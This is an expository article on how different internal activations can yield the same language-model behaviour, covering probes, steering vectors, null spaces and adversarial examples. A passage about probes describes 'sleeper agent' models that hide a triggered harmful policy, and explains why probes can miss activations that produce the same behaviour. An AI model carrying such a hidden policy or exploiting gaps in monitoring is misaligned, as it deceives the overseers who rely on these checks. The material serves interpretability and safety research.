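# Why many distinct activation patterns can produce the same model behaviour

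## What it means for different activations to give the same behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Along the way, it computes many intermediate lists of numbers, each from earlier ones. Researchers call these lists activations and study them to learn how the network produces its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour as one goal of this work.

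Quite different activations can lead to the same output, or to outputs of the same kind, so knowing what a model did is not enough to determine its activations. How much the activations can vary, and why, depends partly on what counts as "the same behaviour".

### Activations and the tools for studying them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often thousands long. This vector is the activation at that layer and position, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

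*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vector changes from layer to layer. A standard layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it, so the activation after layer 20 equals the token's initial vector plus all the updates from the first 20 layers. This running sum is called the residual stream.

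A linear probe reads a property from an activation by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, adding up the results and turning the sum into a prediction, for example that the text has a positive tone. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels and fits the weights that give the fewest errors. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the rest of the network uses the property.

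An intervention directly tests whether a model uses an activation. The researcher replaces or alters the activation, lets the rest of the computation run as normal, and compares the result with the original output. One kind of intervention adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to activations to push the model towards some behaviour. To make a steering vector for refusal, researchers commonly take the average activation over prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts that it answers. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often models refused.

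### The behaviour map and its level sets

If we choose one layer and one token position and hold the activations at the other positions fixed, the remaining layers define a function from the activation at that point to what the model does next. We call this function the behaviour map. A level set of the behaviour map contains all the activations that produce the same behaviour, much as a contour line on a walking map joins all the places at one height.

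A small example shows most of what matters. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, h1, h2 and h3, and the rest of the network simply outputs h1 + h2. Three different patterns then give the output 2:

| Activation (h1, h2, h3) | Output h1 + h2 | Reading of a probe on h1 | Output after setting h1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

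The level set for the output 2 contains every point with h1 + h2 = 2. One equation in three unknowns leaves two degrees of freedom, so the level set is a plane. The activations can move within this plane in two ways. The coordinate h3 can take any value because it doesn't affect the output. The coordinates h1 and h2 both affect the output, but one can rise as long as the other falls by the same amount.

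A probe that reads only h1 gives 2, 0 and 1 for three activations whose outputs are identical. The probe reads h1 correctly, and h1 does influence the output, but h1 is not the quantity that determines it. The last column shows that the three activations respond differently to the same intervention, even though they produce the same output without it.

Steering vectors have the same ambiguity. Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 7) raises the output by 1, so nobody could tell from the output which vector was added. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of this equivalence.

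Real behaviour maps are far more complicated, but the map at the last layer has a short formula. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives it as softmax(U · LN(r)), where r is the final activation and LN is layer normalisation. The matrix U has one row for each token in the vocabulary and produces a score for each token, which softmax turns into a probability. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their spread, so adding the same number to every coordinate of r doesn't change the output. Every level set at this layer therefore contains at least a whole line of activations.

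### Three grades of sameness

At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. By the strictest standard, two activations give the same behaviour only if all of these probabilities are identical. A looser standard requires only that the same token be the most probable. The loosest requires only the same kind of behaviour, such as writing code or refusing a request. Each kind of behaviour spans many tokens and includes countless different texts, and a person or another program has to judge which texts belong to it.

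The level set grows as the definition of "same behaviour" loosens. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the model prints "no" when h1 + h2 is below 1, "yes" when it is at least 1 but below 3, and "certainly" when it is 3 or more. The activations for which h1 + h2 is exactly 2 form a plane, which has no thickness. The activations that make the model print "yes" fill a slab between two parallel planes. If the behaviour is agreement of any kind, "yes" and "certainly" both count, and the level set contains every activation on one side of a plane, which is half of the space.

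A small random change to (2, 0, 0) will almost certainly move it off the plane, where h1 + h2 must equal exactly 2, but will keep it inside the slab. Behaviour stays exactly the same only if the changes cancel or the network ignores them, whereas the looser grades also allow small changes along directions the network uses. The claim that "many activations give the same behaviour" can therefore be nearly trivial or quite surprising, depending on the grade.

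### Different prompts, different activations

At the looser grades, different activations often give the same behaviour. A competent model will continue both "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". Its activations at the last token of the two prompts will generally differ, because the prompts differ in many ways even though the next word is the same.

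Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a strong version of this. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same result, and their theorem concerns the function from prompts to activations. It applies under these conditions:

- The model is a causal decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on itself and the text before it, with at least one attention head per block, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length of text.
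- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies; ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Given all this, with probability one over the random starting weights, any two distinct prompts produce different final-layer activations at the last token.

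The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a real-analytic function of the weights, which must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the activations differ, by making the last position attend to the first token at which the prompts diverge. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activations. Gradient descent keeps that probability at zero because a step can stretch or bend the space of weights but does not collapse a region with volume into a set with none.

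Their experimental results are consistent with the theorem. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations from 100,000 prompts, drawn from encyclopaedia text, web pages and code, and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs closer than one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

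The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, while actual models compute with rounded numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to each layer separately and tested the effect of rounding. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, there were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw none after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The two findings are compatible because rounding activations merges neighbouring points directly, while rounding weights does not.

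Different activations may also differ only slightly, because injectivity doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between them. Von Strauss found that for the prompts hardest to tell apart, the separation per differing token shrank as the texts grew longer.

A model can be injective from prompt to activation and still many-to-one from activation to behaviour, which is the step that level sets describe. Nikolaou and colleagues note that transformer components, taken as functions on continuous vectors, are not injective. Because injectivity gives each prompt a different activation, a thousand prompts that lead to the answer "Paris" produce a thousand distinct activations in that answer's level set.

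Hu and colleagues argue that, under the same conditions, distinct prompts almost surely give distinct next-token probabilities as well. They offer a proof sketch and describe the result as an immediate extension of the earlier theorem. The extra step is to choose the final matrix U so that the two prompts have different most likely next tokens.

Different real prompts often produce the same chosen answer or the same kind of behaviour, but if the extension holds, they practically never produce exactly the same probabilities. An exact level set at the last layer would then contain at most one activation that some prompt produces, and a researcher could reach the other points only by intervening.

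### A separate question: different weights, same function

So far the network's weights have stayed fixed while its activations varied. We can also vary the weights and ask which networks compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strictest case as a change of weights that leaves the output unchanged for every possible input. The simplest example, which *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) also gives, is swapping two hidden units and adjusting the next layer to match. In the three-coordinate example, a second network might store in h3 what the first stores in h1, and output h2 + h3 instead. The input that gave (2, 0, 0) in the first network then gives (0, 0, 2) in the second, and both networks output 2.

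Activations can differ by much more than the order of the units. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single hidden layer, including tiny ones trained on XOR (the task of detecting that exactly one of two inputs is true). They measured how similar each network's hidden activations were for every pair of inputs, which does not depend on the order of the units. Networks with spare units could compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated patterns.

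Such results matter for comparing two models or moving a probe from one to the other. They do not show how much the activations can vary without changing the behaviour of a single trained model, where the weights are fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

### What is at stake for probes

Researchers fit probes to find out what a model is doing without having to trust its output. Barez and colleagues describe a successful probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The probe was a single direction, the difference between the model's average activations on two small sets of prompts. In one set, the model answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and in the other it answered "no". Although neither set needed to contain the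 trigger or the harmful behaviour, the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect ranking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues explained the result by saying that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That is good evidence about the activations in the test, but much weaker evidence about other activations that would lead to the same behaviour.

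The three-coordinate example shows how such a gap in coverage can arise even when researchers are careful. Suppose all the examples available for fitting happen to have h2 = 0, say (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 2). Then h1 equals the output, so a probe that reads h1 scores perfectly on these examples and on new ones from the same source. On (0, 2, 0), however, the probe gives 0 while the output is 2. The error cannot be detected from the fitting examples, because h1 and h1 + h2 are equal on all of them. Barez and colleagues make the related point that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only in that way.

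Injectivity does not guarantee that a linear probe can extract information, even when that information is fully present in an activation. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. To support this, they used an algorithm that recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. But the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model itself until one matches, and it has access to the activations at every position. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum.

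Researchers have several compatible explanations for why many activations can produce the same behaviour. The behaviour may depend on only a few directions in activation space, so activations can differ in the other dimensions without changing it. Some directions may be non-robust, meaning that they predict a label well on ordinary data but a small, chosen change reverses the prediction. This idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so that the features overlap and interfere with one another. A probe may also pick up information in the activation that later layers never use. The opposing view is that training leaves a network far less room to vary than its number of dimensions suggests.

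## Spare dimensions: behaviour depends on few directions

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, while the behaviour a researcher cares about may be a single number. If only that number has to stay fixed, nearly all of the 4,096 dimensions are free to vary. This counting argument is the simplest explanation of why different activations produce the same behaviour, but it is easy to overstate, because a dimension can be exactly free, nearly free, or free only for small changes.

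### Counting the dimensions of a level set

Suppose a model is about to answer "yes" or "no", and we measure its behaviour by the margin, which is the logit (the score before the softmax) for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The gradient of the margin lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate of the activation. Wherever the network is smooth and the gradient is not zero, the nearby activations with the same margin form a surface, possibly curved, with one dimension fewer than the whole space, such as 4,095 dimensions in a space of 4,096.

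Points with zero gradient need separate treatment. If the output is h1² + h2² in a plane, only the origin gives the output 0. If the output is constant over some region, the level set contains the whole region.

Holding more numbers fixed leaves fewer dimensions free. Fixing ten logit differences with independent gradients still leaves 4,086 of 4,096 dimensions free, so the argument remains strong as long as the behaviour depends on far fewer than 4,096 numbers.

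One margin captures little of a model's behaviour, but there is some evidence that a few numbers can also describe much of its behaviour over longer stretches of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies large tables of logits. Each row stands for a text so far, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. With about 10,000 texts and 10,000 continuations, the tables had approximately low rank. If a table has rank k, each text affects the logits for all those continuations through only k numbers. The result concerns activations that real texts produce, and an intervention can create others.

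### The null-space argument

The Jacobian J extends the gradient to many outputs at once. It has one row per output and one column per activation coordinate, and a small change δ in the activation changes the outputs by about Jδ. If a vector v0 satisfies Jv0 = 0, adding it to the activation leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. These vectors make up the null space of J. Its dimension is d minus the rank of J, where d is the number of activation coordinates and the rank is the number of independent directions that affect the outputs to first order.

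In the earlier three-coordinate example with output h1 + h2, J is (1, 1, 0) and has rank 1, so its null space is the plane spanned by (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply the argument to steering in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a steering vector v at strength α shifts the logits by about αJv. Since J(v + v0) = Jv, adding any multiple of v0 to v leaves this shift unchanged. They prove that there are infinitely many equivalent vectors whenever the rank of J is less than d.

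That condition may fail because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives J far more rows than columns. Its rank can therefore reach d, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector.

At the last layer, there can be very few ways to change an activation while keeping the output exactly the same. Standard layer normalisation cancels both a single number added to every coordinate and any positive factor that multiplies the whole activation (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). Unless the final matrix U also cancels some other direction, these are the only two exact degrees of freedom out of 4,096. A common variant, RMS normalisation, does not subtract the average, so it leaves only the overall scale free.

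An activation's scale matters at earlier layers. These layers typically compute their updates from a normalised copy of the activation, so doubling the activation leaves the update the same. But the update then makes up a smaller share of the running sum, so the sum points in a different direction.

### Nearly free directions

Most of the freedom in a real network must therefore be approximate. A singular value decomposition of J measures this freedom by finding d perpendicular directions in activation space, each with a singular value σ. A small move of length s along one of these directions changes the output by about σs.

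Suppose the singular values are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. Moving in any of these directions has some effect, but the same small move has a thousand times less effect along the last direction than along the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath define an effective rank by counting only the singular values above some fraction of the largest. The effective rank here is 2 with a threshold of one hundredth and 4 with a threshold of one ten-thousandth. The number of spare dimensions therefore depends on how large an effect we are willing to ignore. It also depends on the length of the move, since 1,000 units along the weakest direction have the same first-order effect as one unit along the strongest.

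When a model's prediction is confident, small changes to the logits in any direction also have little effect on the probabilities. The Jacobian of softmax is diag(a) − aaᵀ, where a is the vector of probabilities. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) proves that its largest singular value is at most 2(1 − a_max), where a_max is the highest probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 99.9 per cent, the bound is 0.002, so a small change in the logits changes the probabilities by at most 0.002 times as much. A large enough change can still make another token the most likely.

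The linear argument also breaks down for large moves. Suppose the output is h1 + h3². At h3 = 0, the h3 direction lies in the null space, and moving 0.1 along it changes the output by only 0.01, but moving 3 changes it by 9. The level set still has two dimensions, because h1 can fall as h3² rises, but it is curved, so adding a fixed vector along h3 moves the activation off it. This curvature has little effect on the claim that many activations share a behaviour, but it is a much bigger problem for the claim that many steering vectors are interchangeable at every strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove only the linearised version of the interchangeability claim. They argue that the error is negligible at the strengths they used, because their experiments found no difference between the vectors.

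J also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the output is h1 + h2 on one prompt, h1 + h3 on a second and h2 on a third. Each prompt leaves two dimensions free, but no direction is free on all three. A steering vector has an exact equivalent across prompts only if the null spaces share a direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that extra prompts would not remove the ambiguity, but they assume that the output depends on the same subspace for every prompt.

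Averaging over prompts does not solve this problem. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) computed Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer of four open models, using prompts that included encyclopaedia text, code, mathematics and news. The singular values of the average Jacobian were quite different from those of the individual ones. A direction that raises the margin by 5 in one context and lowers it by 5 in another has an average effect of zero, although it matters in both.

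### Why random directions rarely matter

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. The squares of its cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, so a random move must be about 64 times as long as a move along the gradient to change the margin by the same amount.

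If the behaviour depends equally on k directions in a d-dimensional activation space, a random vector typically has a fraction √(k/d) of its length in the subspace they span. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, that fraction is about 16 per cent, so a long enough random vector can visibly change the behaviour.

Steering experiments partly support this. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model do a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction had an effect of 0.175, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. The weak effects of random directions are therefore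 little evidence about the effects of directions that come from the model's own activations.

Two perpendicular steering vectors can both change the output, and can do so in the same way. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular and both raise the output by 1. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar pattern with vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but their effects on behaviour overlapped along a shared axis of agency. Researchers have also found hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each lead a model to write code. Such vectors lie at least partly outside the null space, since they change the output.

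### The orthogonal-perturbation test

Venkatesh and Kurapath made the most direct attempt to show spare dimensions in steering. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose activations they report as 2,048-dimensional, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They computed the steering vector v in the usual way, as the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, taken at the last token in a middle layer.

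They then drew a random vector, removed any component along v and added the remainder to v. Each model answered 100 new prompts ten times with v and ten times with the perturbed vector. A scoring function based on marker words, sentence length and other features of style rated each text from 0 to 1. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

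An early version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour. With ten random seeds, it gives these results:

| Model and trait | Cohen's d | Correlation of scores | Score with the orthogonal vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
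| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

A later version extends the test to five traits and reports mean Cohen's d values of 0.119 and 0.131. It also reports that vectors extracted for the same trait by different methods led to similar scores, even though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Venkatesh and Kurapath take these results as evidence that many different vectors are equivalent in practice.

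The equivalence was weaker in an experiment with other kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics, emails and ethical dilemmas. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, and seven values were above 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect.

### Did the steering do anything?

If v and a perturbed v produce equal scores, the perturbation may lie in directions that do not affect the behaviour, or neither vector may have moved the trait much. In the second case, almost any two vectors would look equivalent. To distinguish the two, we need to know how large the perturbation was and how far v moved the trait from its level without steering.

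The size of the perturbation is unclear. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that they chose it so that the perturbed vector was about as long as v. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding a perpendicular vector one-fifth as long as v increases the length by only 2 per cent, but adding one as long as v increases it by 41 per cent. The perturbation must therefore have been fairly short, unless they rescaled the result afterwards. They do not report the length of v, which would settle the question.

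The paper also gives no numerical score for unsteered text, but the last column of the table shows that a random vector unrelated to formality, used alone, gave 96.8 to 100.4 per cent of the formality vector's score. The other traits show the same pattern. If v had moved the traits far and the random vector had not, these percentages would be well below 100.

Formality may have had little room to rise in any case. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the steering strength, the average formality scores with the two vectors differed by less than 0.022 in Qwen and 0.023 in Llama. They describe these differences as less than 2.5 per cent. If the percentages are relative to the scores, the scores were around 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

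The perturbations did affect the logits. In a further comparison, a random orthogonal vector of the same length as the steering vector shifted the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far, whereas a vector in the null space would have shifted them by almost nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the steering vector shifts the logits coherently towards one style, while the random vector's scattered changes average out. That may well be right, but then the random vector alone should leave the trait at its unsteered level. The random vector's score nearly equalled the steered score, so the steering vector cannot have raised the trait much.

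The comparison of extraction methods has the same weakness. Two vectors that point in largely opposite directions can have the same effect. For example, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but both raise h1 + h2 by 1. The reported cosines are therefore compatible with spare dimensions, but equally compatible with vectors that have very little effect.

Weak steering would not be surprising. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links unreliable steering to prompt pairs whose activation differences point in different directions. Their average then represents none of them well, and adding it as a steering vector may fail to produce the behaviour.

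The experiment shows that a coarse score cannot distinguish the vectors, but not that they differ only by a null-space component. The result would be more convincing if v moved the trait far from its unsteered level, v plus a long orthogonal vector moved it equally far, and the orthogonal vector alone did not move it.

### How many directions matter?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also try to measure the effective rank. They report 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen, and say that the null space takes up 94 and 86 per cent of the dimensions. Their formula for the size of the null space, d minus the rank, gives 98.6 and 93.2 per cent for the values of d they list. The published percentages would fit a space of about 1,000 dimensions. The early version of their paper illustrates the argument with a much higher effective rank, about 3,100 in a 4,096-dimensional space, which would leave 996 free dimensions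 rather than the 4,039 left by a rank of 57.

A rank of 57 is also hard to reconcile with the shifts in the logits. If Llama's logits depended equally on 57 directions and on nothing else, a random vector's projection onto those directions would be only about 12 per cent as long as the vector itself. The random vector could then shift the logits at least half as far as the steering vector did only if the steering vector also lay mostly in directions that don't affect the logits.

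A more basic problem is that the estimate comes from the covariance of the activations (how much they vary in each direction), not from the Jacobian. Suppose the output equals h1, and on ordinary prompts h1 varies between −0.1 and 0.1 while h3 varies between −10 and 10. An analysis based on covariance would keep h3 and might discard h1, the only coordinate that affects the output.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by an average Jacobian can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in activations. They connect this to work at Anthropic by Gurnee and colleagues, who used an average Jacobian to find directions linked to what a model can put into words. The activations' components along these directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. A direction's small share of the variance is therefore not evidence that it is spare.

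*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) examines the computation more directly. In models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, Golden froze the nonlinear parts of the network at the values they took for each input. This turned the whole computation for that input into a matrix multiplication, which reproduced the predicted output vector with a relative error of around one millionth at standard precision. The matrices had very low rank, so a few directions in the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) accounted for most of the output.

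Golden's matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian, however. Many models use Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), and his method treats the sigmoid as a constant. Near x = −1.28, this gives a slope of about 0.22, while the true slope is zero. The matrix correctly shows how the current output is built from the input, but it doesn't always show correctly which small changes to the input leave the output the same. Golden also found that the matrix changes sharply a short distance away from the input.

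These studies make it plausible that only a modest number of directions strongly influence the model's behaviour on any one prompt. They do not yet reliably establish how many dimensions are spare in a transformer, or show that the same dimensions are spare on every prompt.

### The same argument in biological networks

Neuroscientists have made a similar argument. Recordings of animal brains show that individual neurons can change what they respond to over time while perception and behaviour stay stable, which is called representational drift. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which a large population of neurons computes on a few hidden quantities, called latent variables.

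Each latent variable is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. With N neurons and K latent variables whose weight vectors are linearly independent, the activities can vary in N − K dimensions without changing any latent variable. A network with 1,000 neurons and two latent variables has 998 such dimensions. Because the sums are linear, changes of any size along these dimensions leave the latent variables exactly the same, along with any behaviour that depends only on them.

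In the main version of the model, if two activity patterns start with the same latent variables and receive the same outside input, their latent variables stay identical as the network runs, and the difference between the patterns decays exponentially. This happens because each neuron's activity decays at a fixed rate and the input it receives from other neurons depends only on the latent variables. A transformer's residual stream has no such built-in decay, so a difference carries forward unless later layers cancel it.

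The activity can still look complicated. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its combined input, so a few latent variables can trace a curved path through many dimensions of neural activity. As with the covariance estimates for language models, the activity can vary in many more dimensions than the computation uses.

The argument is independent of the work on steering vectors, but it assumes that a few linear sums carry everything relevant to the computation, which remains uncertain for transformers. The simulations also show that redundant neurons can be useful. Dinc and colleagues built networks to hold a state for about a second using simulated neurons that react within about a millisecond. A thousand neurons were too few, and the task required about a million, even though a single latent variable described the state.

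## Non-robust directions: what adversarial-example theory explains

Spare dimensions explain why some changes to an activation have no effect on the rest of the network. Research on adversarial examples covers the opposite case, where a change that should not matter reverses a classifier's output. A linear probe is a small classifier, so this research helps explain how its output can differ sharply between two activations that produce the same behaviour.

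An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. In images, the changes are often invisible to people. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples by distance. A point has an ε-adversarial example if the classifier gives a wrong label to some point at most ε away. Distance can mean the straight-line distance, the largest change to any one coordinate, or the number of coordinates changed. Researchers first demonstrated such examples in 2013, and three explanations from the following years have shaped the field.

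### Many small changes add up

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause them. A linear classifier's score, like a linear probe's, is a weighted sum of its input's coordinates. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

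Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and each coordinate can change by at most ε = 0.01. The score can then move by up to 0.01 with 10 coordinates, and by up to 10 with 10,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so with 10,000 coordinates they typically move the score by only about 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that leaves the digits readable. They also showed that resistance to random noise is different from resistance to changes chosen to cause errors. A neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of their adversarial digits. Adding random noise of the same size to its training data lowered the error rate only to 86.2 per cent, whereas training a network on adversarial examples lowered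 it to 17.9 per cent.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed an alternative to the linear explanation, which they described as generally accepted. Later evidence counted against the linear explanation for deep networks. Many networks divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function within each one, so if the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that adversarial directions cross more region boundaries than random directions do.

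This objection doesn't affect the arithmetic for a classifier that really is linear. A linear probe is exactly linear in its input activation, so small changes across 4,096 coordinates can add up to a large change in its score.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet the nearest error they could find from a random point on the inner sphere was only 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

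This closeness provably follows from the error rate, whatever the model. For accuracy p in n dimensions, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For an accuracy of 99 per cent in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million.

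The proof uses the arrangement that keeps a given number of errors as far as possible from all other points, which is a cap around one pole of the sphere. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface must extend almost to the equator, and most points are near the cap.

Gilmer and colleagues also found that a model can be almost perfectly accurate even when most of its coefficients are wrong. They trained a simpler network whose decision depends on 500 coefficients, one for each input dimension. Perfect accuracy requires every coefficient to lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points because the deviations cancelled out. The researchers calculated that in 2,000 dimensions,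 a model of this type could ignore 62 per cent of the input and still have an estimated error rate of about 1 in 100 trillion.

Shafahi and colleagues extended the geometric argument to any classifier and to less regular data. They assume the classifier labels every point and the density of each class has an upper limit. If a class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to that class, their bound implies that in 4,096 dimensions at least 99.6 per cent of the class's points are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05. In 100 dimensions, the guarantee falls to about 45 per cent.

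The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about density. If the class is a thousand times as dense in places as an even spread would be, the same formula guarantees nothing at that distance, even in 4,096 dimensions. Real images are concentrated in this way because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the length of the image vector and the change needed to fool every possible classifier, so robust classification is no harder or easier than before. By contrast, classifiers of small colour photographs were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than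 its dimension.

Gilmer and colleagues found similar limits to their own theorem. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of images and was an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone did not force them to be so close. Researchers are still developing the approach, for instance in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

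The theorems are even harder to apply to activations. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, a model's prompts produce only a finite set of activations, which doesn't have the kind of density the theorems require. The theorems could apply if noise were added to spread the activations out, but we can't assume that real activations resemble points scattered evenly over a sphere.

### Features that predict well but break easily

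Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a different explanation. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With the two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary data, but a small, chosen change to the input can make it indicate the wrong class.

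A two-coordinate example shows why training would favour such a feature. Suppose h1 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while h2 averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between the classes is ten times smaller along h2 but twice as large relative to the spread, so h2 is the better predictor. If the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear score is h1 + 40·h2. At the average of the first class, this score is 5, and lowering h2 by 0.2 changes it to −3.

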